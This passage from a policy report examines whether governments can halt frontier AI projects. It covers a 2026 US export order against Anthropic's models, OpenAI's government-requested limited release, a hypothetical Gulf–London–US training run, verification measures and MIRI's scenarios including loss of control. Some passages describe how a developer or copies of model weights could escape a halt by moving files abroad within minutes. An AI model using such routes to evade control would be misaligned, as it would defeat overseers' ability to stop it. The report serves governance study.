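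Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no category of export controls covered access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that the model's answers were informational materials, which sanctions law protects. Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the same department at the time and praised the administration's "ongoing partnership".

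Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)), so no judge ruled on its arguments. The government can use the same doubtful legal theory again, and the next company to receive such an order will not know whether it has to obey.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, it introduced its GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which is Sol. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown the models to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, would start with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 partners. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved each one individually.

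OpenAI agreed but objected to making the arrangement a "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer networks. It called its consent a short-term step and the best way to achieve a wider release within weeks. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz (2026)).

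Formally, this was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

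A request backed by such a threat can achieve more than the order itself. Export controls cannot lawfully keep an American in Ohio from using a model, but OpenAI's limited release did so for 13 days. There was also no order to challenge in court. But this method depends on the developer's cooperation, and OpenAI had reason to expect a short delay.

### What the order could and could not stop

In June, the government showed all five components of the capacity to halt, but some of them only barely. Its knowledge of the flaw in Fable 5 came from Amazon's chief executive, although officials had tested the model before its release. A trusted partner can't provide such a report about a model that a developer keeps to itself, because the partner can't test it.

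Officials also had to decide whether the flaw justified restricting the models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under the first, a government can restrict a model only if it lets attackers do something new. Under the second, it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take back an ability that has already spread. The second test is also easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But it would cover almost every frontier model, and the government did not apply it consistently in June.

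The government's legal authority was doubtful, but it was enough because Anthropic chose not to challenge it. The government's reach was nearly complete because the company and most of its computing power were in the US. However, the government had no practical way to switch off the models itself, so Anthropic's staff had to do it.

The government's political will is harder to judge. The administration acted within a day but began to retreat after two weeks. The order had cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, and allied governments had complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Officials may have lifted the controls because the fix satisfied them or because the ban was becoming too damaging. Either way, the episode does not show that the government could keep a leading model off the market for a year.

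The order hardly affected development. It did not forbid training, and Anthropic's American staff could keep using Mythos 5 to write code or build its successor. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people who fear AI might welcome the order because it could slow the technology down (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The only clear way it could have done so was by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the two models, which lasted until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5. Rozenshtein warned that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

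### Harder cases

A developer that refused to obey would have faced penalties under the Export Control Reform Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The government could also have sent letters to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sold access to Fable 5 through their cloud services. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, so those two companies could have stopped the model without Anthropic's help. A developer with its own data centres, such as xAI, would be harder to shut down because the government would have to prosecute it or ask a court for help. The developer could then challenge the government's weak legal theory by arguing that it had exported nothing.

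A better-prepared developer could obey the wording of such an order and still defeat much of its purpose by checking customers' passports, shutting out foreigners and continuing to sell the model to Americans. The June order gives developers a good reason to prepare these checks, since they would then lose far less business under a second order. If they do, this kind of order would be less effective at halting a model.

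The order would have been almost useless against a model whose weights were already public, because there would have been no central server to switch off and people abroad could have kept running their own copies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the earlier US control on weights excluded open models because nobody could contain them after publication.

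A foreign developer would have had even less to fear. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit demonstration that had alarmed officials, but its developer, Moonshot AI, is in China and could ignore a letter from Lutnick. The US could try to keep such a model out of its own market, and the Harvard Law Review essay mentions an executive order on foreign information technology that suits imports better than exports. Blocking the model might stop some American companies from relying on it, but attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

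## Halting a project spread over several countries

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic and most of its chips were in the United States. A project spread over several countries is harder to stop, because each government can act on only part of it.

Suppose an American AI developer rents 100,000 H100 chips in a Gulf state from a data centre company that the local government partly owns. The developer is halfway through a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its research team in London designs the training methods and supervises the run over the internet. The developer keeps copies of the half-trained model in the Gulf, in London and at its US headquarters, where it has another 20,000 chips. Early tests suggest that the finished model could help people make biological weapons, but the developer wants to carry on.

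At 40% of their top speed, the Gulf chips perform about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, so the second half of the run will take 72 days.

### What each government can stop

The US has more legal grounds to act against this project than against one that stays in Texas. The company pays rent to a foreign landlord, so the president could block the payments under IEEPA after declaring an emergency. Sending the weights to London or the Gulf is an export, but BIS no longer has a standing control on the weights of advanced models. To restrict the export, it would have to send the company an "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. The letter could forbid further transfers but would not recover the copies already abroad.

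If the company obeyed a US order to stop, its managers could shut down all three parts of the project in a day. But the Gulf landlord might want to finish the model itself, using its own engineers and the copy in its building. The US has less power over the landlord than over the company. It could refuse to let the landlord buy more chips, and American chips remain subject to US export law after they leave the country. WilmerHale points out that the remote-access rule of November 2026 covers even data centre operators that had no part in importing their chips. But the rule's data centre control would apply to the landlord only if it rented the cluster to a company from a country such as China, so it would not cover the landlord finishing the American model on its own.

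The Gulf state could stop the training run fastest, by cutting off the electricity. But it would lose income, and the company could resume the run from its American copy. With a fifth as many chips, the remaining work would take about 362 days instead of 72. The shutdown would delay the model by about 290 days, or less if the company found more chips to rent.

Britain could use its emergency powers to bar the London team from working on the project and to seize the team's servers, but the cluster would keep running. The team's absence would matter most if something went wrong that only its members knew how to fix.

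| Government acting alone | What it can stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Work at headquarters and on the US chips; rent payments; new chip supplies | Training in the Gulf, if the landlord wants to finish the model; use of the London copy, if the team there defies the company |
| Gulf state | The cluster and the use of the copy stored there | Slower training in the US; use of the US and London copies |
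| United Kingdom | The London team and its servers | Training in the Gulf; all work in the US |

If the US and the Gulf state acted together, they could take away almost all the project's chips and stop the training, but the London team could still use its copy of the half-trained model. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters fits in the memory of 16 H100s, which the team could rent from many cloud companies. Governments can therefore stop a large training run by controlling only the big clusters, but they would have to find every copy of a model to stop people from using it.

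They would also have to act at the same time. A file of this size takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit connection. If the US announced its order on a Monday and Britain followed on Friday, the company would have four days to send copies to other countries. The three governments would therefore need to agree in secret beforehand, which would be difficult if they had never planned for such a case.

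The US could also try to keep companies from putting clusters abroad. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies that build AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he gave no details on enforcement and had not yet told his officials about it. Such a tax might bring more of the next generation of clusters under US jurisdiction. But it might not affect the company in the example, which has built nothing abroad and only rents.

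### Technical measures for a coordinated halt

Even governments that agree to halt a project need to find its chips and check that they have stopped. Barnett and colleagues list the technical measures this would take and grade how ready each one was as of July 2025. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means putting the measure into practice would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists. A high grade does not mean that any government has adopted the measure.

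| Measure | Grade in July 2025 | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Partly in place: BIS receives monthly reports on some shipments to five countries, none of them in the Gulf |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Partly in place: Nvidia's software covers over 100,000 chips; a US bill would require tracking |
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring data centres | High | Proposal: no international inspectorate exists |
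| Restricting work at the data centre | High | Operators can cut off customers; an international system is a proposal |
| Restricting work through the chips themselves | Low | Proposal |
| Compute thresholds for training | High | In EU and some US state law, where they trigger safety duties rather than a ban |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium | Companies do this themselves; common international standards are a proposal |
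| Banning research into more efficient algorithms | Medium | Proposal |
| Verifiably shutting down chip factories | High | Proposal |

In the example, governments would start with the records of chip makers and distributors, which should show that 100,000 chips went to the Gulf. Inspectors would then visit the data centre and count the chips. If some were missing, location tracking could help find them. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking will become harder the longer governments wait to start, because they will have to trace more chips that companies have already sold or moved.

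The inspectors would next have to make sure that the chips were not training a model. The surest way is to switch them off, but this would also stop harmless work, such as running a hospital's software. Governments could instead limit how fast the chips exchange data. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train one large model, whereas a few can answer a user's question by themselves. Inspectors could also try to tell training from other work by taking measurements from outside, such as the building's electricity use. Software could also monitor the chips, but Barnett and colleagues think it may be easier to get around.

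None of this would retrieve the copy in London. For that problem, Barnett and colleagues suggest preventive measures, such as securing weights better and building models that run only on particular hardware, though they gave the second measure a low grade.

Barnett and colleagues also propose a halt to the production of new AI chips. Advanced chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and there are only dozens of them, so rival countries could easily check that they had closed and would not need to inspect each other's data centres. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early halt to production could have prevented most of that growth. But it would not affect the Gulf cluster, whose chips already exist.

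Most of the plans examined depend on at least some measures with a low grade. Governments could therefore begin with shipment records and inspections, but they could not yet run a halt that allowed harmless work to continue and reliably blocked everything else.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Which of these measures governments build depends on how they respond to advanced AI in general. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four possible responses. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks AI is currently on course for catastrophe. They rate each response by how likely it is to lead to four bad outcomes: humans losing control of AI, malicious people misusing it, war between great powers, and "lock-in", such as a permanent dictatorship.

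| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | What a developer gains by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Little, unless a country with many chips stays outside |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | Little, because the US would treat the move as a security threat |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Freedom from the few rules that exist |
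| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Lighter rules, but no protection from foreign attack |

In the first scenario, countries build an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let them jointly stop dangerous AI projects. They may later use it for a worldwide halt, which MIRI thinks could last decades. The company in the example could not move its project to any participating country. But a country that refused to take part could charge more for its data centres, since developers would have few other places to go.

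In the second scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI itself and uses it to establish control over AI development everywhere. The government would probably bring the Gulf cluster and the London team into its own project or shut them out. This would largely end regulatory arbitrage, because a private developer could hardly escape to another country. But no other government could halt the American project, and the US government would have little reason to halt it.

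Under a light-touch approach, governments leave AI mostly to private companies, as they largely do now. A company could choose its locations freely, although it would have few rules to avoid. Barnett and Scher do not expect this to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. The US order of June 2026 supports that prediction, since a government that generally opposed AI regulation still intervened when it saw a threat to national security.

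In the last scenario, countries hold back each other's projects by threatening to sabotage them. The company might find a Gulf state that allowed its training run, but another country could then disable the cluster with a cyberattack. Small states may be less able to prevent such attacks. The threat works only if security is strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but too weak to keep out foreign governments. It would also become less effective if training needed fewer chips, because projects would be harder for rivals to detect.

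The ratings are MIRI's own judgements and depend heavily on its belief that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than humans. Someone who expected researchers to solve that problem might think a national project safer than a halt that delayed new medicines for decades. But Barnett and Scher also argue, more modestly, that governments should be able to stop AI development if they ever decide to, whether or not they expect to do so. One can accept this without accepting their forecast. The main drawback of creating such an off switch is that the wrong people could gain control of it.

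### Common rules and duties on cloud companies

The US, Britain and the Gulf state could adopt the same law, for instance by requiring a licence for every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company would then gain nothing by choosing one over another. But identical laws would not stop the whole project unless each government also agreed to enforce the others' orders. The Gulf state would have to shut down the cluster because officials in Washington had refused a licence, even if its own officials disagreed.

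Governments may sign common rules and then enforce them differently. A state that earns rent from a computing cluster has a reason not to inspect it closely, much as Ireland had with tech companies. Agreement among a few countries could still cover most of the world's large clusters, and rules limited to dangerous training runs would be easier to agree on than rules for all AI. Inspectors from other member countries could address lax enforcement, though many governments would be reluctant to let them in.

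A second option is to regulate whoever operates the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies could secure their data centres, keep records, check on their customers and help enforce the law. For a halt, the operator would have to know who was behind each large customer, report unusually large training runs, and cut off a customer when a government ordered it to. A government could then stop a project even if the developer refused to cooperate.

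The BIS remote-access rule already requires chip suppliers to identify a foreign data centre's customers. According to WilmerHale, its limit on computing power is less than half of what a company could have received in a small, licence-free order under the AI Diffusion Rule. The remote-access rule does not require operators to report large training runs by American companies, nor does it give BIS a switch to stop them.

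Cloud companies object that they should not have to spy on their customers' work. An operator can count chips and hours without reading a customer's data, but this does not show what the customer is doing. BIS ran into this problem when it exempted computing used only to recommend products or content, because someone has to check that the chips are not training a chatbot instead.

These duties also fail if the operator is on the developer's side. The Gulf landlord has a financial interest in the project, and developers such as xAI largely run their own data centres. A law could apply the same duties to companies that use their own chips, but it would then have to rely on inspectors rather than an independent operator.

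### Conditions on chips and market access

The US could overcome some of the landlord's resistance without a treaty by attaching conditions to chip sales. Exports of advanced chips to the Gulf have needed a US licence since 2023. A licence for the cluster could require the landlord to accept inspections, keep tracking software running and shut off the chips in an emergency. A landlord that refused would lose access to replacements and to the next generation of chips.

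However, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model. Suppose the compute required for a given level of ability halves every eight months. A training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. In less than five years, it would take about 750, roughly the limit in the BIS rule. A government that controlled only large clusters could no longer prevent anyone from training such a model.

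Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor universities, small companies and eventually personal computers. MIRI proposes restricting research into more efficient algorithms as well. Barnett and colleagues mention banning certain kinds of research, watching what researchers do on their computers, and tracking where important researchers go. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and many scientists would resist them. Chip controls are therefore much better suited to a halt of a few years than to one of decades, though a few years might be enough to build defences against a particular danger.

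A government that hosts no part of the project could use market-access rules to put pressure on the company. The EU could bar the finished model from sale in Europe unless the company had followed certain rules during training. But the company could give up those sales and keep the model for its own use. To prevent this, the EU could ban the sale of all the company's models until it halted the dangerous one. That would threaten revenue the company already earns, but it would also deprive European customers of models that were not dangerous, and the company would probably challenge the ban in court. A company whose investors were willing to fund a secret project could still refuse to halt it.

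### A treaty

A treaty could combine these measures. MIRI favours an agreement in which countries would first register their chips and allow inspections, and could then act together to restrict training they judged too dangerous. *A Narrow Path*, another proposal that Barnett and colleagues examine, would prohibit artificial superintelligence for two decades. It would combine an international treaty with national licences for large training runs and bans on dangerous abilities, such as self-improvement.

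In the example, a treaty could specify in advance who decides on a halt and how quickly each country must act. The Gulf state would not have to improvise while the company copied its files, and the US could check for itself that the cluster was off.

States outside the treaty could still host developers, and how serious this is depends on the state. If the Gulf state stayed outside, the members could stop selling it chips, and the chips it already had would gradually become obsolete. They could not do this to China, which makes its own chips and has its own frontier developers. A treaty without China might delay a single project, but it could not halt frontier AI worldwide. A treaty without the US would be even weaker, since most of the world's AI compute is there.

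Governments with the power to halt projects could also abuse it by stopping foreign competitors, protecting favoured companies or exempting their own military projects. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand international authority over AI, and MIRI's medium rating for lock-in reflects a similar danger. Barnett and colleagues reply that controlling AI after it has spread would require even more intrusive measures. This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not explain how to limit this power.

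A treaty could reduce the danger by dividing the power to halt projects. It could require several countries to approve a halt, leave each government to carry it out on its own territory, and make the order expire unless the countries renewed it. Courts could hear a developer's complaint afterwards. Each safeguard has drawbacks; for example, a country that could veto a halt could also protect a dangerous project of its own. A reasonable compromise might be to let any large member impose a short halt but require the approval of several members to extend it.

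### The US–China dialogue

No existing treaty comes close to this. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the US, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, requires countries to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. But it leaves the decision to each country and does not require countries to apply it to national security.

The US and China took a smaller step in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where China says "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

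Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before such a channel could work, each government would have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 licences, thought the September agreements might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

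On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange ideas on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could help with a future halt more than the incident channel would, because governments that used similar tests would be more likely to agree that a particular model was too dangerous to finish.

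Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these were or when the two countries would negotiate them. During the same trip, he said that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Binding limits on training seem unlikely to satisfy both statements.

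Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even if both countries kept this promise, it would limit how their armed forces use AI rather than which models their companies train.

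So far, the two governments have mainly agreed to share more information. They have announced no common threshold for dangerous training, no inspections and no duty to stop a project at the other's request. The dialogue does not include Britain or the Gulf states, so it would not help the US shut down the cluster or recover the London copy. If China agreed to stop similar projects, the dialogue could make an American halt easier to defend at home, because opponents could no longer argue that China would overtake the US.

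The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The US still had no federal law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents, so the government could tell Beijing only what it had discovered itself or what companies had volunteered.
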